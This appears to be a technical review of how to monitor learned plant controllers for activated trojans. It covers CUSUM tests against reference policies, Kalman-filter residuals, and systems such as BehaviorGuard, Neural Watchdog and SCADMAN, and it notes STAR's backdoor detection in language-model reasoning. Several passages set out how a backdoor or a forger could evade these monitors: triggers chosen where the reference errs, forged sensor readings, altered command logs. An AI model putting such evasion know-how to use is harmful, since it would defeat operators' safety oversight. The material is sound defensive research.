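These detectors also limit the probability of an early false alarm. A long mean time between false alarms does not ensure this, because a test that raises an alarm on the first reading with probability one half, and otherwise waits 60 days, also averages 30 days between false alarms. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, proves that an e-detector with threshold $b$ raises a false alarm within its first $t$ readings with probability at most $t/b$. For the 30-day monitor, the chance of a false alarm on the first day is therefore at most 1 in 30.

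## Scoring the controller's commands against a trusted reference

How fast CUSUM and related tests detect a trojan depends on what their scores compare. A monitor at the water tank could score the valve openings, the water level or both. If the openings are accurately recorded and activation changes only the controller's behaviour, the openings contain all the evidence, and the monitor needs no model of the tank.

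### Why the plant's physics cancels

Write $s_t$ for the measurements at step $t$, here the level and the demand, and $u_t$ for the valve opening. Let $\pi(u \mid s)$ be the probability, or probability density, with which the controller issues command $u$ when the measurements are $s$. Each turn of the control loop has two parts. The plant produces new measurements, and the controller responds to them with a new command:

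$$P(s_{t+1}, u_{t+1} \mid s_t, u_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, u_t)\;\pi(u_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})$$

Let $\pi_0$ be a clean controller and $\pi_1$ the controller after activation. Water flows through a half-open valve at the same rate under either, so the first factor is the same before and after activation and cancels in the log-likelihood ratio:

$$z_{t+1} = \ln\frac{P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, u_t)\,\pi_1(u_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})}{P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, u_t)\,\pi_0(u_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})} = \ln\frac{\pi_1(u_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})}{\pi_0(u_{t+1} \mid s_{t+1})}$$

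This is the conditional score that Lai's theorem requires for data with feedback, and computing it requires only a model of the controller. If the controller has memory, the monitor must condition on the history of measurements and commands, not just the latest measurements.

The rising water adds no evidence of its own, because it follows from commands that the monitor has already scored. Ordinary changes in demand also drop out, since they belong to the plant's factor. The information rate is the divergence between the two controllers, averaged over the states that the plant visits after activation:

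$$I = \mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\int \pi_1(u \mid s)\,\ln\frac{\pi_1(u \mid s)}{\pi_0(u \mid s)}\,du\right]$$

A trojan that opens the valve fully therefore produces no evidence, and does no harm, in states where a clean controller would do the same. A single command can be strong evidence when the two controllers differ sharply. If a clean controller opens a certain breaker with probability 0.001 and the trojan does so with probability 0.99, one such command scores $\ln 990 \approx 6.9$. This is almost half the threshold of 14.8 that gives at most one false alarm in 30 days at one sample a second.

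A customer who triggers the trojan by drawing water in an unusual rhythm changes the demand, and hence the plant's factor, for a few steps. A monitor that scores only commands ignores this evidence, but its false alarm guarantee still holds because the average of $\pi_1/\pi_0$ under a clean controller is 1 regardless of demand.

*Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (2023) studies the opposite case, in which the plant changes while the policy stays fixed. CUSUM then runs on the plant's transition probabilities, and the detection delay depends on which commands the policy issues. A monitor that scores only commands would miss a leak in the tank. This is an advantage for detecting trojans, because the leak should not set off the alarm as long as the reference responds to the falling level as the controller does.

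### When the cancellation fails

This argument holds only if the monitor sees the true commands. A monitor that receives only measurements has to compare how the level moves under a clean controller with how it moves under a trojan, which also requires a model of the tank. Such a monitor cannot detect some changes to the commands. *Covert Adversarial Actuators in Finite MDPs* (2025), which studies attackers in control of a system's actuators, describes an attacker who switches from one action to another without altering the probability of moving between any two states. The same could happen in a tank with two identical inlet valves, where a trojan that uses the second valve in place of the first changes every command without affecting the level. The town's water is safe in that case, but the second valve may wear out early.

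An altered log is worse than a missing one, because the monitor then computes the scores of a clean controller while the tank fills.

The argument also fails when sensor values are false, because the measurements no longer come from the plant alone. Suppose the forged demand reading of 73.1 litres a second triggers a trojan that opens the valve fully. A monitor that reads the forged meter calculates that the valve should be about 73% open, a gap of 27 points. A monitor with its own meter measures the true demand of 50 litres a second and calculates that the valve should be 50% open, a gap of 50 points. The second monitor also raises an alarm when the controller is clean but acting on the forged reading, so its alarm indicates a wrong command but does not identify the cause.

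A skilled forger can leave little evidence for either kind of test to detect. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers an attacker who first learns a model of the system to keep the forged data consistent with it. The paper compares how long the attacker must spend learning before mounting an undetectable attack with how long the defender must spend learning to detect the attack. Both have plenty of time to learn if the plant runs the same way for years.

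### Why a trojaned network cannot be its own baseline

The argument also needs a usable $\pi_0$. Many learned controllers compute a probability for every possible command, and these probabilities look like a free supply of $\pi_0$. They are useless for this purpose. A trojaned network is one fixed function, $\pi^\dagger$, with the same weights before and after activation, and only its input changes. When the trigger is present, the network gives the harmful command a high probability because its training rewarded exactly that. Scoring the command against the network's own output gives

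$$\ln\frac{\pi^\dagger(u_t \mid s_t)}{\pi^\dagger(u_t \mid s_t)} = 0$$

at every step, activated or not. The baseline has to describe what a clean controller would do in the same state, trigger included, and that information must come from somewhere else.

*STAR* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict this, because it used CUSUM to detect backdoors in the step-by-step reasoning of language models with the suspect model as its own reference. For each word fragment the model produced, *STAR* compared the fragment's probability given the prompt with its probability without it, and fed the logarithm of the ratio into Page's recursion with a drift allowance. Across models of 8 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, the area under the curve (AUC) was close to 1. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked case scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one,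 so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

The method works because the attack is in the prompt and the model's weights are clean, so removing the prompt restores clean behaviour. The equivalent for a controller would be removing its measurements, but it needs those to control the plant, and removing only the trigger requires knowing what the trigger is. Park and colleagues also ran the test after the model had finished its answer, whereas a plant monitor has to run while the controller is moving the valve.

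Reporting only a detector's AUC can hide a badly placed threshold. For one attack on the Qwen3 8B model, they report an AUC of 0.9997 but an F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, of only 0.61. The scores separated attacks from non-attacks almost perfectly, but the threshold was in the wrong place. A high AUC shows that a good threshold exists, but a plant operator still has to find it without examples of the trojan.

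### Where a reference can come from

Four sources are available, and they differ mainly in how closely they predict a clean controller's commands.

| Reference | Cost | Main source of error | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean copy, trained independently | A second training run with a separate simulator, data and staff | Two good policies can choose different commands in the same state | A trojan that both copies share |
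| Classical controller | Little, if the plant already has one as a fallback | The learned controller differs from it by design | Shifts smaller than that difference |
| Model fitted to trusted logs | A long record without activations, and refitting after every update | States that are rare in the record | Trojan behaviour that the record contains |
| Overall distribution of past commands | Almost nothing | The full daily spread of commands | Ordinary commands at the wrong time |

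**An independent copy** can serve as a reference, but the owner can't simply run it instead of the original because either controller could contain a trojan. If two controllers with separate origins disagree for long, that suggests at least one is faulty, although two clean controllers will also disagree. One policy may hold the tank at 3 metres with constant small adjustments while another lets the level wander and rarely moves the valve, and both could earn the same reward. Training several copies shows how large such differences are, but costs several times as much. Many owners can't afford to train even one copy, and the published defences for downloaded policies usually assume that they can't.

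A classical controller is a hand-written rule, and one often exists for the same job as the learned controller. The presentation *Pixels to Policies Securing AI* lists two classical methods and cooperative reinforcement learning as alternatives for the same layer of voltage control in small power grids. The classical methods are proportional-integral (PI) control, which reacts to the current error and its running total, and model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model of the plant. Such rules are easy to inspect, which makes it hard to hide a trojan in them. But a learned controller that saves material and energy, like the one at the Fadhili gas plant, must issue different commands from the controller it replaced, and a trojan's commands can be mistaken for these legitimate differences.

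A further problem with using a PI controller as the reference is that its running total keeps growing or shrinking while the learned controller runs the plant, because the PI controller's own commands have no effect. Engineers prevent this by continually resetting the total to match the actual valve position, so that the PI controller can take over smoothly as the fallback. But this reset also makes the reference follow valve changes caused by the trojan, so a lasting offset disappears from the residual after the first few steps. The monitor needs a separate copy of the PI controller without this reset, and another way to keep its total in bounds.

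**A model fitted to logs** imitates the controller from recorded pairs of measurements and commands. The logs can come from the suspect controller itself, because Ma and colleagues' attacker tries to make the trojaned policy match a clean one wherever the trigger is absent. The closer the match, the better the logs from the trojan's dormant periods represent clean behaviour. A new model fitted to these logs should not reproduce the response to the trigger, because the trigger does not appear in them. The approach fails if the attacker activates the trojan repeatedly while the owner is collecting the data. It is also unreliable in states that the logs hardly cover, such as the first severe frost.

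In *Detecting Anomalous Agent Decision Sequences Based on Offline Imitation Learning*, Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024) built a detector on such an imitation model. The detector extracts two features: how good each action is and how the actions follow one another. The second could help detect a trojan whose individual commands all look reasonable.

**The overall distribution of past commands** does not account for the plant's state. Suppose the valve opening averages 50% over the day with a standard deviation of 20 points. During the morning peak, the clean controller holds it at 80%, which is 1.5 standard deviations above average. A CUSUM designed to detect a 5-point shift against this baseline gains 0.34 on each reading, so every morning it raises a false alarm after 43 seconds. An 80% opening at three in the morning, when it would fill the tank, gets the same score as one during the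 morning peak.

### Deterministic controllers and the valve example

In operation, many learned controllers give exactly one command for each state. The ratio $\pi_1/\pi_0$ is then zero, infinite or undefined, and the log-likelihood ratio is useless as it stands. The monitor can use the residual instead:

$$e_t = u_t - r(s_t)$$

where $r(s_t)$ is the reference's command for the current measurements. With a perfect copy of the clean controller as the reference, the residual would always be zero before activation, and a single nonzero value would prove that something had changed. In practice, all the noise in the test comes from the reference's errors. If these are Gaussian and independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the trojan shifts the command by $\Delta$, the score and the information rate are

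$$z_t = \frac{\Delta}{\sigma^2}\left(e_t - \frac{\Delta}{2}\right), \qquad I = \frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Suppose a trojan opens the valve to 55% instead of 50%. With one sample a second and the threshold of 14.8, the detection delay depends on the reference as follows.

| Reference error $\sigma$, in points | Information rate $I$ per sample | Delay, in samples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 30 |
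| 10 | 0.125 | 118 |
| 20 | 0.031 | 474 |

The delay grows with the square of the reference's error, so halving the error cuts the delay to a quarter. Few other improvements to the monitor could shorten the delay as much. At the tank's slower sampling rate, the delay is about 40 seconds for an error of 2 points and about 17 minutes for an error of 10 points.

The weak part of this calculation is its assumption that errors are independent. A reference's error depends on the state, so if demand stays steady for an hour, the error does too. Consider the monitor with $\Delta = 5$ and $\sigma = 2$. Its sum rises when the residual is above 2.5 points and falls when it is below. If the reference is 3 points too low at a certain demand, the clean controller's residual stays at +3, each sample adds 0.625, and a false alarm follows in 24 seconds. If the reference is 3 points too high, a trojan's 5-point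 shift leaves a residual of +2, and the sum keeps falling back to zero. An attacker who knows the reference could pick a trigger that occurs only in states where the reference is too high.

The reference's lasting errors must therefore stay below half the shift the monitor is meant to detect. Making the baseline depend on the load removes some of these errors. The test for bounded readings also tolerates lasting errors if the average gap stays under the test's limit. With a limit of 5 points, however, a trojan's 5-point shift provides almost no evidence.

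### The closest experiment to a direct test

Without a direct test on a trojaned plant controller, the closest evidence comes from *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025), which applies a CUSUM to the continuous commands of learned controllers. The attacker in that study takes over one member of a cooperating team at run time and replaces its commands.

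Each team member carries a neural network that predicts its neighbours' next commands from its own observations. The prediction is a Gaussian distribution with a mean $\mu_t$ and a covariance $\Sigma_t$, and the network learns it from normal runs. In effect, this is a reference fitted to trusted logs, with the useful addition that it also estimates its own uncertainty in each state. The score compares the density at the actual command $a_t$ with the highest density of the prediction:

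$$z_t = \ln\frac{f(a_t)}{\max_x f(x)} = -\frac{1}{2}\,(a_t - \mu_t)^\top \Sigma_t^{-1} (a_t - \mu_t)$$

If the prediction is right, this score has mean $-d/2$ and variance $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of components in the command. Neither depends on the state, so the mean stays constant even when the controller's commands vary, and the monitor can look for a shift in it. Kazari and colleagues run one CUSUM for each direction. The score falls when the commands are further from the prediction than usual and rises when they are suspiciously close to it, as they might be if an attacker's commands lacked the usual random variation.

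They tested the detector in four simulated tasks, including a group of walkers that carry a load together and a row of pistons that push a ball. The attacks ranged from random commands to an adversary trained to minimise the team's reward. Against the most damaging attacks, the detector's AUC exceeded 0.95 in all four tasks. The detector also outperformed an earlier kind designed for discrete commands, such as the one in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by the same three researchers.

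A hijacked controller and an activated trojan look alike to the monitor, since both change the distribution of commands in a given state, so the result is encouraging for trojan detection. But the longest task lasts 200 steps and two last only 25, so the experiments can't show how often the detector would raise a false alarm over the 2.59 million samples of a month. The score uses only the clean distribution and is not a log-likelihood ratio, so the bound of $e^h$ on false alarms does not apply. Kazari and colleagues also acknowledge that the scores are not independent, and rely on the experiments to show that CUSUM works anyway.

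The score requires no guess about the size or direction of the trojan's effect, but it is slow to detect small shifts because it squares the residual. For a single valve and a shift of half a standard deviation, the score's mean moves from −0.5 to −0.625, which is only 0.18 of the score's standard deviation. Detection would take roughly eight times as long as with a CUSUM designed for the right shift. For a shift of 2.5 standard deviations, as in the first row of the valve table, the mean moves by 4.4 standard deviations and the disadvantage is negligible.

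Classical changepoint detectors also did worse than another method in a reinforcement learning study by Nasvytis, Sandbrink and Foerster, who looked for anomalies in what an agent observes. Their method, which performed better, extracts features from the time series and passes them to an ensemble of decision trees. The anomalies were not trojans, however, and the detectors worked on raw, high-dimensional observations. Scoring commands against a reference gives one number per step, which suits a CUSUM much better, but only if the reference is good.

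### BehaviorGuard

Most defences against trojans in reinforcement learning look for the trigger. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), for example, uses simulated planning to search for sequences of moves that make a policy perform badly, then steers the policy away from them. This search may expose a trojan, but it does not show when one activates. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) instead monitor the policy's output in *BehaviorGuard*, which they describe as the first online defence for both single agents and teams.

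At each step the policy computes a probability $p_{t,k}$ for each of its $K$ possible actions. From clean runs the defender has the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ of each probability. If $v_{t,k}$ is the number of standard deviations between $p_{t,k}$ and its clean mean, the drift score is

$$b_t = \frac{v_{t,1}^2 + v_{t,2}^2 + \dots + v_{t,K}^2}{2}$$

A small constant added to each $\sigma_k$ prevents division by zero. The score has almost the same form as Kazari and colleagues' but a very different baseline. Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are averages over all states, so the reference is the overall distribution of past behaviour. The method can use the policy's own probabilities because it compares them with their past averages, not with themselves.

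The threshold is the 95th percentile of the drift score in clean runs. Once the score exceeds it for five steps in a row, the guard starts replacing the policy's action with a reference action, with probability 0.5 at each step. The guard takes the reference action from a stored list of the most typical action at each time step in clean runs, and returns to the start of the list when it reaches the end.

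Yu and colleagues tested the guard on four Atari games, three two-player contests and two cooperative learning methods, with 1,000 rounds per setting.

| Task | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score | 445.3 | 33.1 | 517.8 |
| Space Invaders, score | 722.2 | 114.1 | 783.2 |
| Seaquest, score | 1,662.8 | 141.2 | 1,656.1 |
| Pong, score | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |
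| You-Shall-Not-Pass, wins | 48.7% | 18.3% | 47.8% |
| Sumo-Humans, wins | 33.0% | 15.9% | 36.6% |
| Run-To-Goal, wins | 49.9% | 18.8% | 49.7% |
| QMIX team, wins | 99.1% | 21.9% | 96.9% |
| COMA team, wins | 95.1% | 35.7% | 94.2% |

The guard restored almost all the lost performance, and switching it on left scores without the trigger about the same. Against sequence-based triggers, it recovered 98% of the lost performance in single-agent games and 95% in cooperative ones, while two defences that reconstruct the trigger recovered between 74% and 88%. The guard added little computation, with the 1,000 rounds taking 16.2 minutes instead of 13.8.

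The detection figures are harder to interpret. The AUC was above 0.90 on all the Atari games, but the detector classifies complete runs as clean or trojaned, using the average drift over the run and the share of steps with rare scores. Yu and colleagues argue that trojaned policies drift slightly even without a trigger. If so, the detector can expose a trojan before anyone activates it, but the same drift makes the moment of activation harder to recognise. On the three contests, the full method, which also measures how abruptly the drift scores change, detected 88–92% of triggered runs at a false positive rate of 1%. Without that measure, it detected 45–52%.

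The paper reports neither a detection delay nor a time between false alarms. Both can be estimated for the five-in-a-row rule under the assumption that steps are independent. A clean step exceeds the 95th percentile with probability 0.05, so the chance that any given five steps all do so is

$$0.05^5 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{-7}$$

The average wait for such a run is 3.4 million steps, or 39 days at one step a second. That is close to the 30-day standard used for CUSUM.

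The guard would intervene wrongly far more often than once every 39 days if the steps are correlated, as they are in a plant and almost certainly in a video game. Suppose the score still exceeds the threshold 5% of the time, but each exceedance has a 90% chance of being followed by another. A new run of five then begins about once every 305 steps, so the guard intervenes wrongly about every five minutes. An operating mode that pushes the score over the threshold and accounts for 5% of the time would set off the guard for 72 minutes a day. The stable game scores in the Atari tests could mean either that there were no false alarms or that occasional wrong interventions did no harm.

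The rule is also slow to detect small shifts because it uses only whether each score exceeds the limit, not by how much. If the valve residual's errors are independent and the reference error is 2 points, the rule would detect the 5-point shift in 10 samples, compared with 5 for CUSUM. With a reference error of 10 points, it would take about ten hours, compared with two minutes for CUSUM.

The correction suits a plant less well than the detector does. It replays a list of typical actions by time step, which makes some sense in a game that starts from nearly the same position each time. A tank has no fixed starting point, and replaying the usual valve opening for 7:10 a.m. ignores the current water level. Half the harmful commands also still reach the valve, so even if the stored openings happened to match the demand, the tank with its valve forced open would overflow after about six minutes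 instead of 200 seconds.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. The baseline may need recalibration when conditions change, the reference correction is simple, and they have not yet tested against attackers who design a trojan to minimise drift. They also have not extended the drift constraint to continuous commands, such as those a valve receives, and leave this to future work.

### Watching the network's neurons

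A detector can also monitor the activity inside the network. Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, showed why looking for strange inputs isn't enough. Their trigger in the game Breakout was a single missing tile, which looks like an ordinary part of the game, and an existing defence that filters out unusual input features failed to remove it. They then examined the neurons of the network that chooses the actions. Vyas's doctoral thesis, *Adversarial Backdoors in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), calls the resulting tool Neural Watchdog.

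The experiments used a small grid world in which an agent must cross a river of lava to reach a goal. Three extra squares of lava vary in position, and when they form a cross with the river, the trojaned agent walks into the lava. Without this trigger, the trojaned and clean agents both reached the goal in about 95% of 1,000 test episodes. Some neurons stayed near zero when the goal was in view but varied widely when the cross was in view. The differences were statistically significant for nearly all 256 neurons, but Vyas attributes much of this to the large sample and warns that neurons with only slight differences could cause false alarms.

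The detector needs no examples of the trigger. It records the activity of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and sets a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, for instance at the 2nd and 98th percentiles. It flags an episode if too many neurons go outside their limits. With these percentiles, Vyas and colleagues detected 92% of the triggered episodes and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean ones, for an F1 score of 0.94. The thesis gives an AUC of 0.96 for these percentiles and 0.98 for the best of the nine pairs of limits.

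The F1 score is the highest from 720 combinations of limits and counts, and choosing that combination requires triggered episodes, which a defender doesn't have. A defender could still set the count from clean episodes alone by fixing the false positive rate. But a false positive rate of 3% is far too high for a plant. The clean episodes averaged about five steps, so one false alarm in 33 episodes is one in about 170 steps, or one about every three minutes at one step a second.

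Vyas and colleagues scored whole episodes, reported no detection delay and left the order of events within an episode to future work. A nonparametric CUSUM could address both omissions. With limits at the 2nd and 98th percentiles, an average of about 2.6 of the 64 neurons should be out of range at each clean step. The monitor would sum how far the count exceeds a reference value set somewhat above 2.6. A sustained activation would push the sum to its threshold, while a brief disturbance would not. How well this would work depends on how strongly the neurons react to ordinary changes in load, which tests in a single grid world can't show.

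Because the limits come from past activity in all states, the baseline goes out of date as the plant changes. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026), which applies a similar idea to teams of cooperating AI agents, addresses this by gradually moving the baseline towards the recent activity of agents that seem normal. Moving it gradually limits the influence of compromised agents that the detector has missed. In a plant, a moving baseline would reduce false alarms from seasonal change, but a trojan that shifts the controller's behaviour slowly enough would also shift the baseline.

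## Scoring the plant's response

A trusted reference for a learned controller is hard to obtain, but many plants already have a good model of their physics because engineers needed one to design them. Physics-based detection uses that model to check whether the plant responds to its commands as predicted. It does not check whether the controller gave the right commands. The approach comes from fault detection, a field more than four decades old according to *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016). The paper gives the example of a water tank. If the intake valve opens and the water level doesn't rise, something is wrong with the controller, the valve or the sensor.

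### Predicting the next measurement

The standard detector starts from a state-space model, which Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, write as

$$x_{t+1} = F x_t + G u_t + v_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + \eta_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the physical state of the plant, $u_t$ the commands and $y_t$ the sensor readings. The matrix $F$ describes how the state evolves on its own, $G$ how the commands change it, and $C$ which parts of the state the sensors measure. The last terms are $v_t$, the random disturbances in the plant, and $\eta_t$, the sensor noise. For the water tank, the state is just the water level, $F$ and $C$ are both 1, and $G u_t$ is the rise from the valve's inflow in one step. The measured demand enters as a second known input.

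Because of the sensor noise, the detector has to estimate the true state, which it does with a Kalman filter:

$$\hat x_{t+1} = F\hat x_t + G u_t + L\,(y_t - C\hat x_t)$$

The terms $F\hat x_t + G u_t$ move the last estimate forward according to the physics, and the term with the gain $L$ corrects it towards the latest measurement. Noisier sensors call for a smaller gain. The residual is the difference between the measurement and its prediction:

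$$r_t = y_t - C\hat x_t, \qquad \Sigma = C P C^{\top} + R$$

If the model is right, the residuals are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, which depends on the covariance $P$ of the estimation error and the covariance $R$ of the sensor noise. The residuals are also independent from one time step to the next, even though the water levels are not. This independence makes them suitable for CUSUM, but it is lost if the model omits a persistent effect, such as a slow leak.

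Suppose the noise in the tank's level sensor has a standard deviation of 4 millimetres, and small unmeasured flows move the level with a standard deviation of 1.8 millimetres per step. The best gain is then 0.36, and the residual has a standard deviation of 5 millimetres. If the filter predicts 3.000 metres and the sensor reads 3.007, the residual is 7 millimetres and the filter raises its estimate by about 2.5 millimetres.

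### From the residual to an alarm

A plant with many sensors has many residuals at each step. The detector combines them into one number,

$$g_t = r_t^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,r_t$$

which measures each residual relative to its normal noise and allows for correlations between sensors. With $p$ sensors and no attack, $g_t$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $p$ degrees of freedom. Its mean is $p$ and its variance $2p$, whatever the plant. For the tank, $g_t$ is the squared residual in millimetres divided by 25.

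The simplest test raises an alarm when a single $g_t$ exceeds a limit. A windowed test adds up the last $\ell$ values and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with $p\ell$ degrees of freedom. Tunga and colleagues work out both for a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors and a false alarm rate of 5% per reading. The limit is 7.81 for a single reading, 21.03 for a window of 4 and 179.58 for a window of 50. Divided by the window length, these limits are 7.8, 5.3 and 3.6, so a longer window detects smaller lasting deviations. A false alarm rate of 5% would be intolerable in a plant. To get one false alarm in 30 days at the tank, the limit for a single $g_t$ would have to be 21.3, which corresponds to a residual of 23 millimetres.

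CUSUM can also use $g_t$ as its score, with a drift allowance $b$ subtracted at each step. Tunga and colleagues require $b$ to be at least $p$, the clean average, and recommend a value close to $p$ for the tightest detection. This choice requires a high threshold when false alarms must be rare. At exactly $b = p$, the sum no longer tends to fall back to zero in clean running and wanders like a random walk. With one sensor, a mean time between false alarms of 30 days would then require a threshold of about 720.

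The likelihood ratio suggests a better allowance. The score for a doubled standard deviation, $0.375\,x_t^2 - 0.693$, equals $0.375\,(g_t - 1.85)$, so the right allowance for a doubling of the tank's residual noise is 1.85. The $e^h$ bound then gives a threshold of $12.5/0.375 \approx 33$. The test detects the doubling in about 15 readings, compared with 240 for $b = 1$. But it becomes very slow if the residual's standard deviation grows by less than 36%, because the average $g_t$ then stays below the allowance.

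Published thresholds need checking before reuse. The reactor example lists a CUSUM threshold of 0.86 with $b = 3$ for the same 5% false alarm rate, but more than a quarter of clean readings exceed 3.86, and one such reading is enough to raise an alarm. The paper's simulations do not use that threshold, so the error does not affect them.

Urbina and colleagues instead apply the nonparametric CUSUM to the absolute residual $|r_t|$. If the residual is Gaussian, $|r_t|$ averages 0.8 standard deviations while the trojan is inactive, or 4 millimetres at the tank, so the drift allowance has to be larger than that.

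### Harmful commands that leave no residual

A single step at the tank shows the detector's blind spot. In every row of the table, the level starts at 3 metres and the demand is 50 litres a second. The sensor reads 2 millimetres too high, except in rows where an attacker replaces the reading.

| Situation | Command | Actual opening | Predicted level | Measured level | $g_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
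| Normal running | 50% | 50% | 3.000 m | 3.002 m | 0.16 |
| Forged level reading | 50% | 50% | 3.000 m | 2.900 m | 400 |
| Valve jams fully open | 50% | 100% | 3.000 m | 3.052 m | 108 |
| Trojan opens the valve fully | 100% | 100% | 3.050 m | 3.052 m | 0.16 |

The detector raises an alarm immediately for the forged reading and the jammed valve. In the trojan case, it predicts that the fully open valve will raise the level by 5 centimetres, and the level rises by that amount, so the residuals stay normal for all 20 steps until the tank overflows.

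The algebra shows that this holds for any command. Subtracting the filter's equation from the plant's gives the estimation error $e_t = x_t - \hat x_t$:

$$e_{t+1} = (F - LC)\,e_t + v_t - L\eta_t, \qquad r_t = C e_t + \eta_t$$

The term $G u_t$ appears in both equations and cancels, so the residual does not depend on the command. In the factorization of the control loop, the detector scores only the plant's factor, which a trojan leaves unchanged.

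Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, state the general limit for linear systems, which is that an attack is undetectable if some normal operating condition would produce the same measurements. They leave known inputs out of their analysis because these don't affect whether an attack is detectable. A trojan's commands are known inputs to any monitor that records them. They also prove that injecting a test signal into the plant leaves the set of undetectable attacks unchanged. At the tank, such a signal would only confirm that the valve works.

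An autoregressive model is cruder because it predicts the next level from earlier levels without using the command, but it can be more sensitive to a trojan. If the level has been steady, the trojan's first 5 centimetres produce a large prediction error, but so does every large legitimate command. Urbina and colleagues recommend models that include the commands because such models predict the plant more accurately. That accuracy removes the false alarms, but also the accidental sensitivity to trojans.

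Their survey treats a compromised controller as a separate case, in which the command no longer matches the correct control algorithm's output. It proposes checking the commands with a redundant controller, which it calls straightforward to implement. That is true for a hand-written algorithm, but a redundant copy of a learned controller has to come from one of the imperfect sources of a reference policy.

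### Putting the clean controller inside the prediction

One way to remove the blind spot is to predict the whole closed loop. The filter then uses the command that a clean controller $\pi_0$ would issue, not the command that the valve received:

$$\hat x_{t+1} = F\hat x_t + G\,\pi_0(\hat x_t, d_t) + L\,(y_t - C\hat x_t)$$

When the trojan opens the valve fully, this filter still predicts 3.000 metres, so the next residual is about 50 millimetres and $g_t$ jumps to about 100. A smaller offset is also visible in the residuals. If the trojan opens the valve 5 points further than a clean controller would, the level gains an unexplained 5 millimetres per step. The filter adjusts its estimate by only 36% of each residual, so the average residual grows from 5 millimetres towards 14. With an exact reference, a likelihood-ratio test would detect this pattern in about six readings, or one minute.

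This test needs an exact reference controller. If the reference is wrong by 5 points, a clean plant produces the same residuals as one with an active trojan. Using the reference to predict the level doesn't remove its errors, but only converts them from valve points into millimetres. However, the monitor no longer needs a record of the commands, so an altered log cannot mislead it as long as the level sensor's readings are correct.

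In *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested closed-loop prediction on 11 drones and ground rovers. Their model takes the target, such as a desired roll angle, and predicts the angle the vehicle should reach, with the controller's behaviour built into the equations. They fitted the coefficients to data from a few test missions and approximated each vehicle's controller as a simple PID law, which is PI control with an added response to the error's rate of change.

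The monitor adds up the prediction errors over a fixed window, compares the total with a threshold, and resets it to zero when the window ends. Choi and colleagues based the window length on the largest time lag between model and vehicle in normal missions, and the threshold on the largest total error in any window. For one drone's roll angle, the window was 2.6 seconds and the threshold was 91 degrees. The monitor detected forged sensor signals, forged motor commands and corrupted controller parameters, with no false positives in normal operation.

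Corrupting the parameters is the attack most like a trojan, because the motors then follow commands from a faulty controller. But the targets were vehicles, not plants, and the monitor ran inside the control program, which the attackers could not alter. A trojan could alter that program, so the monitor would have to run on separate hardware. Resetting the total at the end of each window also loses evidence that CUSUM would keep.

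Operators can run the open-loop and closed-loop filters side by side to narrow down the cause of an alarm. If only the closed-loop residual grows, the plant is responding correctly to its commands, and the likely cause is the controller or the reference. If both residuals grow, a sensor, a valve or the physical model is at fault.

### Recomputing every controller's commands

SCADMAN, a monitoring system by Adepu, Brasser and colleagues (2018), in *Control Behavior Integrity for Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems*, applies the redundant-controller idea to a whole plant. Industrial plants usually divide the work among several programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small computers that each run a few valves and pumps. SCADMAN merges the code of all the PLCs into one program and runs it on a separate, protected computer, next to a model of the plant. In each control cycle it goes through four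 steps:

1. It compares the sensor readings with the values that the physical model predicted from the previous cycle.
2. If they agree, it feeds the readings into the merged program to compute which commands the PLCs should issue.
3. It compares these commands with the ones the PLCs report.
4. If those agree too, it passes them to the physical model to predict the next readings.

For tanks, the physical model is the same water balance as in the tank example. For pipes, the model multiplies the flow by 1 for each pump or valve along the way that is on, and by 0 for each that is off.

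Adepu and colleagues evaluated SCADMAN on seven days of recorded data from a working water-treatment testbed. The testbed treats 5 US gallons (19 litres) a minute and has six stages, six PLCs and 68 sensors and actuators. The data include 36 attacks that other researchers had used before, and SCADMAN detected all of them. It also detected attacks that replayed old sensor values, as Stuxnet did when it sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges.

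At first, SCADMAN had a false positive rate of 0.36% with a 5-millimetre tolerance on tank levels. If the rate refers to the 496,800 data points, that is almost 1,800 false positives, or one every six minutes on average. They arose because PLC code contains many rules such as "close the valve when the level reaches 800 millimetres". When the predicted level reached the limit one cycle before or after the real one, the merged program and the PLC briefly gave different outputs for the valve.

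Adepu and colleagues removed these errors with a method they call error-margin multi-execution. Wherever the program's next step depends on a sensor value $s$, SCADMAN runs it three times, with $s$, $s + \epsilon$ and $s - \epsilon$. It raises an alarm only if the PLC's actual command matches none of the results. In the worst case the number of runs triples with every sensor, but SCADMAN can limit this by repeating only the cycles that show a mismatch. No false positives remained at the 5-millimetre tolerance. Processing the seven days of data took 51 hours on an ordinary computer, up from 30 without the extra runs, so the method is fast enough for live use.

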